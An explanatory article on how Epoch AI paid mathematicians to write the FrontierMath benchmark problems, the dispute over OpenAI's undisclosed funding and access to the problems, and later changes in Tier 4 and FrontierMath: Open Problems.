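# How Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write the FrontierMath problems, and the dispute over OpenAI's role

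## What did Epoch AI ask mathematicians to write, and what did it pay them?

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished math problems that the research nonprofit Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write the problems in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, commissioned the work, and many of the mathematicians learned this only afterwards.

Epoch AI began by collecting and organising data on AI models. It now also tracks chips and supercomputers and publishes short analyses of the trends. Most of its money comes from donors, but it also takes commissions from companies and governments. Its *Funders* page lists OpenAI in 2024/25 for "Developing the FrontierMath benchmark", without an amount.

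In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. It stops being useful once models can answer nearly everything in it, and by late 2024 this had happened to two popular mathematics tests, GSM-8K and MATH. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) noted in *FrontierMath*, Epoch's announcement of 8 November 2024, that the best models scored above 90% on both. A benchmark also fails if its questions and answers leak into the text from which models learn. This is called contamination, and it inflates scores because a model can repeat an answer it has seen without doing any mathematics. Epoch responded to both problems by paying for hard, unpublished questions and keeping them off the internet. None of the first six models it tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved more than 2%.

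According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the first complete version had 350 problems, with 300 in the base set (Tiers 1–3) and 50 harder ones in Tier 4, which came later. A revision in June 2026 left 295 problems in the base set and 43 in Tier 4, and twelve of these 338 are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI now describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student. It reserves the phrase "research-level" for Tier 4, but its 2024 announcement applied the phrase to parts of the base set.

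### What a problem had to be

Epoch wanted problems that were original, hard, automatically verifiable and guess-proof.

A problem could count as original without requiring a new theorem. The hardest-rated sample in *FrontierMath problems*, Epoch AI's page of public examples, concerns the smallest positive exponents at which powers of 2 and of 3 leave remainder 1 when divided by a prime. It asks, in effect, for what share of all primes the exponent for 2 is larger than the exponent for 3. Mathematicians already knew that the share is greater than zero, assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had worked out the number. The author's notes give this as the reason for calling the problem original.

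Besiroglu and colleagues expected a typical problem to take a specialist hours or days. "Automatically verifiable" meant a program could check the answer without anyone reading a proof, so every answer had to be an exact integer or another definite object, such as a matrix or a formula. "Guess-proof" meant a solver who had not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the right answer. Reviewers checked each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and looked for shortcuts.

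These demands differ from those of mathematical competitions. Evan Chen, who grades at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and has written questions for Epoch, explains the difference in *FrontierMath*, a post on the blog where he writes as vEnhance (2024). A good olympiad problem needs a creative idea, but it should take little labour to carry out, since contestants have only pencil and paper, and it should need no specialised knowledge. FrontierMath problems also need a creative idea, but they may demand heavy calculation and obscure theory, because the imagined solver has a computer and a library.

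Chen thought this was what made short answers workable. When an olympiad problem has an answer, it tends to be easy to guess and hard to prove, which is fine when people grade the proofs. With a computer available, a problem can require a number that only a well-founded algorithm will produce. Chen conceded that this does not fully replace a proof, but he found the organisers "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems whose answer a solver could extrapolate from small cases.

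### A sample problem and its check

The easiest-rated public sample shows what such a trap looks like. It asks how many nonzero points, up to scaling, lie on the curve

x³y + y³z + z³x = 0

over the field with 5¹⁸ elements. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The remainders 0 to 4 on division by 5 form one, and there is a larger one with 5ⁿ elements for every n. "Up to scaling" means that (x, y, z) and (2x, 2y, 2z) count as the same point.

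Counting the points directly is infeasible because the field has about 3.8 trillion elements. A program that tried every pair of values for two of the variables would have to check about 10²⁵ pairs. The same program runs easily on small fields, and it finds 6 points over the field with 5 elements, 26 over the field with 25 and 126 over the field with 125. Each count is one more than the number of elements in the field, so a solver who trusted that pattern would answer 5¹⁸ + 1.

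That answer is wrong. The published solution uses the Weil conjectures (theorems by now, despite the name), which give the number of points on a smooth curve of this kind over the field with 5ⁿ elements as

N(n) = 5ⁿ + 1 − (α₁ⁿ + α₂ⁿ + … + α₆ⁿ).

The six α's are complex numbers of absolute value √5 that come in three conjugate pairs. The counts 6, 26 and 126 mean that the bracket is zero for n = 1, 2 and 3. Three equations for three pairs are enough to fix all six numbers: they are the solutions of α⁶ = −125, evenly spaced around a circle. It follows that the bracket stays at zero for n = 4 and 5 as well, and that the simple pattern first breaks at n = 6. At n = 18 each α contributes (−125)³ = −5⁹, so that

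N(18) = 5¹⁸ + 6·5⁹ + 1 = 3,814,708,984,376.

The extrapolated answer misses by 11,718,750. (Epoch itself had to correct the first solution it posted, after three readers found errors in it.)

A model submits a short Python function named `answer`, which for this problem only has to return `5**18 + 6*5**9 + 1`. Under Epoch AI's current published settings, the function can run for up to 30 seconds. The model earns one point for a correct result and none for a wrong or missing one. It can run code while working on the problem.

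Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model could skip the argument in the sample above that the six α's are the only possible ones and still be marked correct. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, objected to this in January 2025 in the chat thread *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025). He called it fallacious to equate finding a number with doing mathematics, which to him means proving theorems. He wanted models to write proofs in a language such as Lean, which a computer can check line by line. Epoch had considered Lean, but Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch explained, in a reply discussed on the same chat server (Rute and Eric, 2024), that some of the problems rest on mathematics that Lean did not yet support. The numerical format therefore let Epoch test more of modern mathematics, but a right answer is only indirect evidence of a sound argument.

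### Who wrote the problems

The project began with a pilot funded by Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of GitHub, as Epoch AI disclosed in a footnote to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. An adviser to the pilot later recalled on a web forum that the team had been aiming for olympiad-level problems, and that the adviser had urged them to raise the difficulty to research level.

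Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, in September 2024, as Scientific American reported in *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. He became the project's lead mathematician. By the time Epoch announced FrontierMath that November, more than 60 mathematicians had contributed, including professors, International Mathematical Olympiad question writers and Fields Medal winners.

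The best evidence of the terms Epoch AI offered is its job advertisement, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*. Epoch sought up to three people, full or part time, to write original problems for a new benchmark and review one another's work. It expected to have enough questions within four to six months. Applicants needed a background equivalent to a PhD in mathematics (though not the degree itself), basic Python, and experience with hard problems that require programming, such as those on the puzzle site Project Euler. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad or a record of writing competition questions was a bonus.

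The advertisement was probably for FrontierMath, although the name doesn't appear in it and the copy on Effective Altruism New Zealand's job board has no date. The requirements match, including the secrecy and the mutual review, and Epoch mentioned a pilot. Epoch also expected each full-time writer to produce 30 to 100 questions, so three writers would have produced 90 to 300, and OpenAI commissioned 300. The writers were to report to Ege Erdil, a senior researcher at Epoch, and not to Glazer, which hints at a date before September 2024.

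### What the work paid

Epoch offered full-time writers a flat $2,000 a month, plus a bonus for each acceptable problem, from $300 for the easiest to $1,000 for the hardest. Based on the pilot, it expected full-time writers to earn about $10,000 a month on average.

Of that $10,000, $8,000 would have to come from bonuses. A writer could earn that much in bonuses with 8 problems a month at the top rate or about 27 at the bottom rate. In a month of 21 working days, the writer would have about two and a half days for each of the hardest problems or less than a day for each of the easiest. The targets are reasonably consistent, since 30 to 100 problems over four to six months is between 5 and 25 a month.

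At the advertised rates, which may differ from what Epoch AI actually paid, bonuses for the base set of 300 problems would total $90,000 to $300,000. Flat pay for three full-time writers would add $24,000 to $36,000 over four to six months. Epoch AI advertised three posts, but more than 60 people contributed, so most must have worked under a different arrangement, perhaps for the fee per problem alone.

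During the dispute of January 2025, a forum commenter estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. The commenter based the low estimate on 1,000 problems at $300 each, plus about $100,000 for a project lead, and the high estimate on 1,000 problems at $1,000 each, 60 full-time contractors for three months, and 50% for overheads.

The project lead and the 1,000 problems in the commenter's sum belonged to a different project. Epoch AI's job posting *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking* offered $200,000 a year, for an expected seven months, to someone who would oversee about 1,000 problems ranging from high-school competitions to graduate level. Those problems were easier than FrontierMath's, and the posting described "our recently-announced FrontierMath benchmark" as a separate but related project. It must therefore date from after 8 November 2024, when more than 60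 people had already contributed to FrontierMath. The sum should leave out the project lead and count 300 problems, which lowers the fees from between $300,000 and $1 million to between $90,000 and $300,000.

This removes the basis for the estimate but doesn't give a better total. Epoch AI also had to pay its own staff, and probably reviewers and computing bills. Even its full costs wouldn't show what OpenAI paid, because Epoch AI aims to charge its partners at least as much as industry consultants would.

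Mathematicians disagreed about whether people should be paid for this work. In the thread where Buzzard complained about number-answer tests, Lars Ericson proposed that volunteers build open benchmarks free of nondisclosure agreements, writing, "There's no money in it, but that would be the point." Jason Rute, an AI researcher, reported that some people thought payment creates "weird incentives", while others thought it exploitative to ask for such work without paying. Rute gave an example that supports paying. MiniF2F, an older benchmark, exists in several proof languages, but Rute could find nobody to translate it into Coq. A Coq user had replied that a team should be paid to do the job properly, and Rute thought that might be right, because an existing Lean translation was full of mistakes.

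Epoch paid per problem, which rewards speed, so a writer short of time might prefer several routine problems to one deep one. Epoch countered this by paying up to three times as much for harder problems and by having other writers review each problem before accepting it. But under the advertised terms, the reviewers were also earning bonuses for problems they wrote, and the advertisement offered no separate fee for reviewing.

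### The secrecy rules

Epoch AI required writers to keep their problems and answers off any service that might store them on someone else's servers, such as Slack, Discord or Google Drive. According to a January 2025 forum post, contractors had also signed nondisclosure agreements and could not discuss the problems by email or use Overleaf (a website where many mathematicians write their papers) or Colab (Google's online service for running Python).

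The purpose was to prevent contamination. Text on a company's servers may end up in a later model's training data, and a problem that leaks this way no longer works as a test. Scientific American gave the same reason for the stricter rule Epoch later set for Tier 4, whose writers agreed to communicate only through the encrypted messaging app Signal.

The rules were a sensible protection against accidental leaks, and they were demanding for people used to sharing drafts online. But they covered only what the writers did with the problems. A writer could follow all of them without learning that Epoch's customer itself developed AI models.

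## What were the mathematicians not told about OpenAI?

Epoch AI did not name a sponsor in its public announcement of 8 November 2024. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the sponsorship. Epoch asked for permission before the announcement, but OpenAI agreed only in time for the launch of its next model.

That launch came on 20 December, when OpenAI presented o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, where no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its research paper: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this sentence first made the connection public. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, also thanked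 OpenAI on X. Epoch did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could read them.

On 18 January 2025, a user called meemi wrote on LessWrong, a web forum with many readers in AI safety, that Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding, even on 20 December, and that some of the paper's named authors probably still didn't know. In meemi's view, most of the problem writers had believed that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. Meemi also passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them for "validation", which can mean checking models while they are still in development. Meyer (2025) identified meemi as an Epoch contractor in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, an edition of Fortune's AI newsletter.

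Besiroglu apologised in the same discussion. He confirmed that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model*. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

Epoch's fuller clarification is undated, but it almost certainly appeared on 23 or 24 January. *bruce's shortform*, a running summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats it as the blog version of a thread that Besiroglu posted on X. The post ID, which encodes the time of posting, dates that thread to 23:11 UTC on 23 January. *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, by the economist Paul Romer, links to a copy that the Internet Archive had saved by 10:41 the next morning. Nat McAleese of OpenAI had posted the company's side twelve minutes before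 Besiroglu's thread.

### The terms of the contract

In the clarification Epoch AI described the agreement as follows:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI has the statements and solutions, except for a hold-out set of 50 problems. For those it receives only the statements.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else.
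- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing its involvement.

OpenAI had also promised, only verbally, not to train its models on the material. Besiroglu mentioned this in his apology, but Epoch left it out of the clarification.

Forum readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor replied that this would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check compliance and because people often train on data without noticing. Another reader saw some value in a written promise, since breaking it would expose OpenAI to more legal risk than breaking a vague verbal one.

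A ban on training would still let OpenAI use the problems for hill-climbing, or using repeated scores on a test to decide how to improve a model. McAleese's statement went further than the promise on this point. According to the extracts that bruce collected, he wrote that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 (o3's predecessor) or o3 "at all". He said that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it froze the training data, and that it had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

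meemi welcomed this and conceded that, if it was true, spreading the rumour about validation had been wrong. The schedule makes the denial plausible. By meemi's estimate the writing began around September 2024, which left OpenAI little time to steer a model that it announced in December. But McAleese spoke only of o1 and o3, and meemi still expected OpenAI to use the problems to guide later models.

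People disagreed about how far to trust OpenAI's word. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it. Romer thought this was naive. He argued that a scientist who lies about a result loses a career, but a technology firm in a winner-take-all market may only need the lie to hold until its lead is unbeatable. Romer offered no evidence that OpenAI had lied.

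Jason Rute argued the opposite in the chat thread that he and Ericson opened on 26 January. He said AI researchers had for years loosely trusted OpenAI and Google when the companies said they tried not to train on tests such as MATH or the 2024 olympiad problems, and he saw no reason to stop trusting them over FrontierMath. Joseph Myers, who works on the mathematics library for the proof language Lean, replied that AI companies had used copyrighted and private material often enough for people to suspect that anything a company can access may end up in training. Rute's comparison is also imperfect because MATH and the olympiad problems are public, so every company has the same chance to misuse them, while OpenAI was the only AI company that had the FrontierMath solutions.

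### What Epoch could have told the writers

Besiroglu wrote in his apology that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. A few days later, Epoch AI wrote that the agreement had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

Both statements can be true if the contract barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's name and its access to the problems, but allowed Epoch to say that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu's apology fits this reading. He said Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab, but not systematically and without naming the lab.

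If so, the most a writer could be told under the contract was that an AI company was sponsoring the work. A company can sponsor a test without ever seeing it, so the writer would still have missed the most important part: the sponsor would own the problems and hold most of the answers, while its competitors would get neither.

The reconciliation doesn't explain why Epoch told some writers about the industry money and not others. meemi suggested that the reason could be innocent, since Epoch had perhaps twenty employees and those who recruited mathematicians may not have attended the meetings with OpenAI. Others on the forum suspected that Epoch kept quiet because writers would have refused to contribute if they had known. Epoch conceded that its communication "should have been more systematic and transparent", but didn't give a reason for the failure.

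Epoch had OpenAI's permission to announce the partnership by 20 December, but bruce noted that the writers had reportedly still heard nothing over the next four weeks. The contract does not obviously explain that silence either. Perhaps the permission covered the sponsorship and not the data access. That might explain why Epoch did not mention the access, but not why it didn't tell contributors about the sponsorship, which it had just made public.

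bruce also asked what Epoch had done to secure more openness between receiving the confidentiality terms and signing them, and whether it had considered asking for more than a verbal promise about training. Epoch answered neither question in the clarification. Besiroglu's remark about negotiating harder implies that he thought better terms were within reach. A colleague at Epoch, who had taken no part in the negotiations, read it the same way.

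### The hold-out set

Epoch's descriptions of the hold-out set are harder to reconcile. According to meemi, Besiroglu wrote on X in December that the set was independently funded. In his January apology, he described it in the present tense as a set unseen by OpenAI that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But at about the same time, Glazer wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it. Search Engine Journal reported that he added that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the problems and that the test would be "airtight". He also said that Epoch was choosing the problems at random from a larger batch that would be added to FrontierMath.

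According to the later clarification, Epoch AI was still "finalizing" the set, which OpenAI had commissioned and owned, and OpenAI would receive the problem statements. This supported Glazer's account of the timing but contradicted his account of what OpenAI would see. It also contradicted Besiroglu's account of the funding, unless he meant a different set.

Romer considered the arrangement a sham. He argued that if Epoch can find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI can pay others to solve them, or pay the same mathematicians for their solutions. He compared OpenAI to a rich student who gets every exam question in advance and then hires help with the answers.

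Cheating in this way would take deliberate fraud and the silence of outside specialists. Withholding the solutions protects against more ordinary failures, such as answers accidentally entering training data or staff checking unfinished models against them, but it is a weaker safeguard than Glazer had promised. The confusion continued after the correction. On 26 January, in the discussion with Ericson and others, Rute defended Epoch partly by saying that OpenAI had "never seen" the hold-out problems.

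### Would the writers have taken part?

Carina Hong, a mathematician, reported that six contributors had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most of them were unsure they would have taken part had they known. meemi thought it "definitely true" that some would have declined, but estimated that about 100 mathematicians were involved and did not know how many had been unaware. Six accounts are enough to establish that the omission mattered to some contributors, but not to estimate what share felt the same.

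Lionel Levine, another contributor, wrote in a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post of 19 January, that anyone reading between the lines could tell from the beginning that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. He thought the project struck a worse balance between AI safety and AI capabilities than his other research did, and he drafted an email withdrawing from it but never sent it. In hindsight he was glad he stayed, because he had learned from working on something with direct impact, though he could not tell whether the impact was good or bad.

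Levine's experience is some defence of Epoch, since it shows that a contributor could work out the likely sponsor. But he nearly left because of a guess, which suggests how much a plain statement might have mattered to others. Epoch didn't contest the objection, and Besiroglu wrote that the mathematicians had deserved to know who might have access to their work.

On the smaller complaint of pay, meemi pointed out that many people will work for less at a nonprofit than on a project commissioned by OpenAI. Epoch's largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, which gave it $4.1 million in April 2024. A mathematician who accepted a lower fee to support a charity-funded nonprofit was in fact helping to write problems that a company had commissioned.

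The best available reply is that Epoch's policy is to charge partners at least consultants' rates. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, any profit goes towards its mission, mainly public research. If Epoch applied that policy in 2024, any discount the writers gave funded Epoch's other work rather than lowering OpenAI's price. The writers would still have given the discount without knowing who the customer was. I know of no evidence on how many did so, and meemi called the point relatively minor.

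### Did the work help AI development?

Some of the writers cared about AI safety and did not want to help companies build more capable models. They worried that OpenAI could benefit from FrontierMath without training on it.

A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* explained the simplest way that having the problems could help a company improve its models. AI research is largely a matter of trying many changes and keeping those that work, and a hard new test helps researchers tell which ones do. If Epoch alone ran FrontierMath, and only on finished models, developers would get an occasional score. A company that has the problems can run them whenever it likes, including on small experimental models.

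The post itself suggested a more technical use. Some developers train a "process reward model", a second model that scores the individual steps of an argument so the main model can search for better ones. Difficult problems with known solutions would be good for testing whether the scoring works. The post presented this as a possibility and did not allege that OpenAI had done it.

One reader replied that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself and built a similar set with little delay. The post's author agreed, provided that mathematicians were equally willing to work for OpenAI directly, which is in dispute. If many would have refused, Epoch's silence gave OpenAI work that it could not easily have bought.

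The same reader defended letting companies run the test themselves, because getting the best out of a new model can be very expensive. The reader estimated that OpenAI spent around $400,000 on one attempt at ARC, a test of abstract puzzles. OpenAI could easily afford that, but the same amount would have paid two or three researchers at Epoch.

Epoch AI says FrontierMath was never a safety project. In *Our funding*, it calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, acknowledges that many of its projects may advance AI, and justifies them by what they add to public understanding. This policy is coherent, but it does not answer the writers' complaint, because someone who disagrees with it can decline to work under it only if they know that the work is for an AI company.

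### Was the public misled?

Epoch had promoted FrontierMath as eliminating worries about contamination, and the press repeated this claim. meemi quoted the technology news site Ars Technica as saying the problems stayed unpublished "so that AI companies can't train against it". After the clarification, meemi objected that Epoch understated the problem by describing it as a failure to communicate "clearly enough".

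Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, criticized OpenAI instead. Meyer reported on 21 January that Marcus had called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded that the company disclose the business arrangement and any direct or indirect training on the material. OpenAI had not yet answered Fortune's question about training, and McAleese's denial came two days later.

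Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College, had told Science that it would be "game over for mathematicians" if AI got anywhere on the problems. OpenAI then announced a score of 25%. Buzzard wrote in the thread with Ericson and Rute that he had been "tricked" and that the whole affair was a publicity stunt. Rute thought he was right to feel tricked, because Epoch had made all the problems sound research-level or harder, when about a quarter were at olympiad or undergraduate level. Buzzard's complaint was therefore partly about difficulty, so naming the sponsor would not have resolved it.

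The evidence doesn't support the charge of a publicity stunt, at least against Epoch. Epoch says it asked to name OpenAI before the November announcement, which would have spoiled any plan to reveal the connection later. OpenAI controlled the timing and, for unknown reasons, allowed the disclosure only when it had a record score to announce.

Rute, who declared a conflict of interest as an AI researcher, agreed that Epoch had made "a huge mistake", but thought people were assuming something much worse than what had happened. He noted that OpenAI had itself created the MiniF2F benchmark, and that many older mathematics tests were public, were full of errors or had uncertain copyright status. Myers explained that the affair offended so many mathematicians because anyone can look up research grants in their field in public databases, and papers routinely name their funders. Epoch AI promised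 to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work.

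## What changed when Epoch AI commissioned the harder Tier 4?

In its January 2025 clarification, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned a second set of problems, harder than the first 300. Epoch completed this set, the 50 problems of Tier 4, that summer. This time it named OpenAI as the customer on the project's website. Epoch also reportedly paid far more per problem, and used an OpenAI model to test whether the problems were hard enough.

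The format stayed the same. Epoch's criteria for the writers, listed in Asok (2025), *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, again required problems to be automatically verifiable and guess-proof. If a solution needed heavy computation, the writer had to supply scripts that found the answer in under an hour on standard hardware. Asok, a mathematician at the University of Southern California, points out that researchers often don't know in advance what the answer is, or whether anyone can compute it. Most participants therefore thought of the task as writing suitable problems rather than research problems.

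Bartosz Naskręcki of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań wrote one of them. He told Science in Poland (*Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test that no human could pass*) that Epoch wanted a completely new problem whose answer was a very large number. His solution runs to 13 dense pages, and he thought even a PhD-level mathematician would need a month to find an approach.

Recruiting such people was difficult. Epoch first offered a fee for each problem, but according to Asok, many mathematicians had never heard of the sender and didn't find the offer credible, or weren't interested in the money. Epoch then organised a symposium to speed things up. It advertised on social media and emailed mathematicians directly, and Elliot Glazer interviewed some of the applicants.

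### The Berkeley symposium

About 30 mathematicians met in Berkeley on 17 and 18 May 2025. Epoch AI had asked each of them to prepare a problem that tested a technique from their own research. They worked in groups of six, divided by field, and Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists a judge for each group: Sergei Gukov (topology), Paata Ivanisvili (analysis), Ken Ono (number theory), Igor Pak (combinatorics) and Ravi Vakil (algebraic geometry). The judges were also to assess problems from earlier in the project and give an award for the best one, based on its originality, depth and how long they expected AI to be unable to solve it.

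Few participants arrived knowing which problems would be hard for a model. The group spent most of the first day watching models attempt their draft problems, and then revised the drafts. Glazer surveyed the group to see whether they could predict which problems had been difficult. "We're not very good at that," Ono said in Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, an interview filmed at the meeting.

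In the best-known account of the symposium, Ono told Scientific American that on the first evening he gave OpenAI's o4-mini a problem that experts would recognise as an open question in number theory, "a good Ph.D.-level problem". The model spent two minutes on the literature, tried a simpler version, and produced a correct solution after about ten minutes. Ono called this "frightening". The group eventually found ten problems that the model failed to solve.

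Ono's question may have been "open" only in the sense that nobody had published a solution. Participants were supposed to write problems they could solve themselves, so he presumably had some way to check the answer. Asok adds that models sometimes reached a correct answer by solving a much simpler related problem, which would earn a student a failing grade. He doesn't say whether this happened with Ono's problem.

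Ono was a paid consultant to Epoch at the time. He has since joined Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI tools for checking proofs. He holds shares in the company and works there with Carina Hong, who had reported the complaints of six FrontierMath contributors. His later account is the more modest one, even though his ties to Axiom would give him a reason to talk up AI. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he recalled that the model "might not get the right answer", but that it said the right things and knew the right papers.

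Asok wrote his post with input from five other mathematicians, including Vakil, partly to correct the press coverage. He denied that the meeting was "secret" in any dramatic sense, though attendance was by invitation. Scientific American had described the participants as thirty of the world's most renowned mathematicians, but Asok called them a "rather thin cross-section" of people already interested in AI, most of them from California. He also thought the claim that models were faster or better than mathematicians was exaggerated. The models he saw were good at finding papers and applying standard methods. They showed no aptitude for geometric reasoning, and they got stuck on combinatorics problems that took several steps and some ingenuity, even when participants supplied the right first steps.

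Polskie Radio's *Polish mathematician helps craft ultra-hard exam to test AI's limits* (2025) gives the impression that the group produced all 50 problems over the weekend. This is probably wrong, because Epoch described the symposium as the "capstone" of a longer project, and ten problems would be only a fifth of the set.

### The reported fee of $7,500

Scientific American reported that a mathematician would receive $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* gives the same figure, but it is a reprint of the Scientific American article, so it isn't independent confirmation. Asok mentions a fee per problem but not the amount. He says the payment for attending the symposium was $1,500 plus travel and lodging.

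The condition about o4-mini can't have been part of the first offers, because mathematicians were already discussing those offers at a conference in January 2025 and OpenAI didn't release o4-mini until April. Epoch may have used an earlier model at first, or added the condition later.

If the figure of $7,500 per problem is right, Epoch paid 7.5 times its highest advertised rate in 2024 and 25 times its lowest. Fifty problems would have cost $375,000, more than the $90,000 to $300,000 that the advertised bonuses imply for all 300 problems in the base set. Attendance payments for 30 people would add $45,000.

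I doubt $7,500 was generous for the work involved. In 2024, Epoch expected full-time writers to earn $10,000 a month, and at that rate $7,500 pays for about three weeks. Naskręcki drew on 15 years of research for his problem, which he called "essentially my buried scientific work". He presumably can't publish the solution while the problem is in use, because a model could then look it up.

### Paying for a model's failure

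The 2024 bonuses depended on how difficult a problem was, but under the reported Tier 4 terms, a writer earned the fee only if the model failed to solve the problem. A good reason for this condition is that the participants were bad at predicting what models would find hard. It also stops a writer from collecting the fee for a problem that looks deep but that a model can solve from the literature.

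However, a model can fail for reasons unrelated to mathematical depth. Asok noticed that restating an algebraic geometry problem in terms of commutative rings could change how a model responded, although specialists move between the two descriptions fairly easily. A writer who wanted the fee could in principle get it by rewording a problem.

A model will also "fail" if the writer's own answer is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers submit 100 drafts, that 10 of them have a wrong official answer, and that the model solves 54 of the 90 sound ones. Those 54 drop out. The 10 faulty drafts remain, unless the model happens to make the same mistakes as the writers. The error rate therefore rises from 10% to 22% (10 of the remaining 46). Human reviewers have to catch such errors, and the writer has no financial reason to help them. This effect doesn't seem to have dominated in practice,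 since the corrections that Epoch AI published in June 2026 affected 38% of Tier 4 and 43% of the base set.

Epoch tried to discourage shallow tricks by telling participants to write problems that would be difficult even for future models. This made participants wary of any draft that a model came close to solving. According to Polskie Radio, the group rejected many proposals because models found the right approach too quickly.

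Selecting problems this way could also bias comparisons against OpenAI's models of that period, the opposite of what critics of the funding feared. If Epoch kept only problems that o4-mini failed, o4-mini's score on them would start near zero because of the selection, while a rival with different weaknesses might solve a few.

Some participants doubted that the exercise measured what they cared about. One geometer found it hard to write "interesting" problems within the rules, and many said they wouldn't regard a model's correct answers as understanding.

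### Secrecy

According to Scientific American, the Signal-only rule was part of the nondisclosure agreement that participants signed. Asok says the agreement covered only information about the problems. The two accounts are compatible if the Signal rule also applied only to the problems. Participants did discuss the meeting publicly afterwards, which fits that reading.

The rule had a gap, because participants had to test their drafts on AI models. Polskie Radio reports that they entered fragments in "incognito mode" to prevent memorisation. The text would still have reached the servers of whichever company ran the model, so the writers were relying on that company to honour the setting. This matters mainly for the problems that Epoch meant to withhold from OpenAI, since it was going to give OpenAI the others anyway.

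### Did Epoch keep its promises?

Epoch seems to have largely kept its January promise to future contributors. On the symposium's website, it stated that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to the problems, except for a held-out set. Anyone who read this before applying knew the two main facts that many of the 2024 writers had not known. Epoch did not say there who would own the problems or how many it would hold out. It is unclear what Epoch told the people it approached before the clarification of late January.

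Epoch later published how the 50 problems are divided. Two are public, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the other 48, with their solutions. Epoch withholds the statements and solutions of the remaining 20. OpenAI receives the statements of the base set's hold-out problems, so the Tier 4 terms are clearly better, which suggests Epoch had room to negotiate.

Epoch AI has been similarly open about other customers. When it tested xAI's model Grok 4, it disclosed that xAI had paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits, that there was no nondisclosure agreement, and that Epoch would publish the results whatever they were. Epoch published Grok 4's score of 2% on Tier 4. On its list of funders, it now also commits to disclosing "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry".

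That commitment doesn't cover amounts. Epoch lists most large donations to the dollar, including $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for "FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements", but it gives no sums for company contracts. A single entry for OpenAI in 2024/25 seems to cover both the base set and Tier 4. Outsiders can't tell how much Epoch depended on OpenAI's money. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025, and OpenAI's payments would be minor by comparison if they totaled a few hundred thousand dollars, but not if they totaled several million.

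Epoch hasn't published its contract with OpenAI either. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that transparency with contributors should have been "a non-negotiable part" of the agreement. Outsiders can't check whether the agreement now includes this, or whether OpenAI ever put in writing its verbal promise not to train on the problems.

### The terms of Open Problems

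Epoch changed the arrangement more fundamentally with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. It released a pilot of 14 problems in January 2026, with a grant from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and launched the full set in July. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that Epoch alone owns the collection.

Since nobody knows the answers, Epoch has no solutions to guard. It sells access to the "verifiers", programs that check a proposed solution. One problem, for example, asked for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular group of symmetries. A computer can quickly check a candidate, but no known technique could find one when the pilot began. (Mathematicians working with AI solved it in August 2026.)

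Mathematicians propose problems, and Epoch AI then offers them a paid contract to write the verifier, the exact question for the model and an account of the problem's significance. The pay depends on the amount of work, mostly on how complex the verifier is. Epoch doesn't select problems for being hard for AI, so contributors gain nothing by proposing problems that models get wrong. The main risk is now a faulty verifier. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

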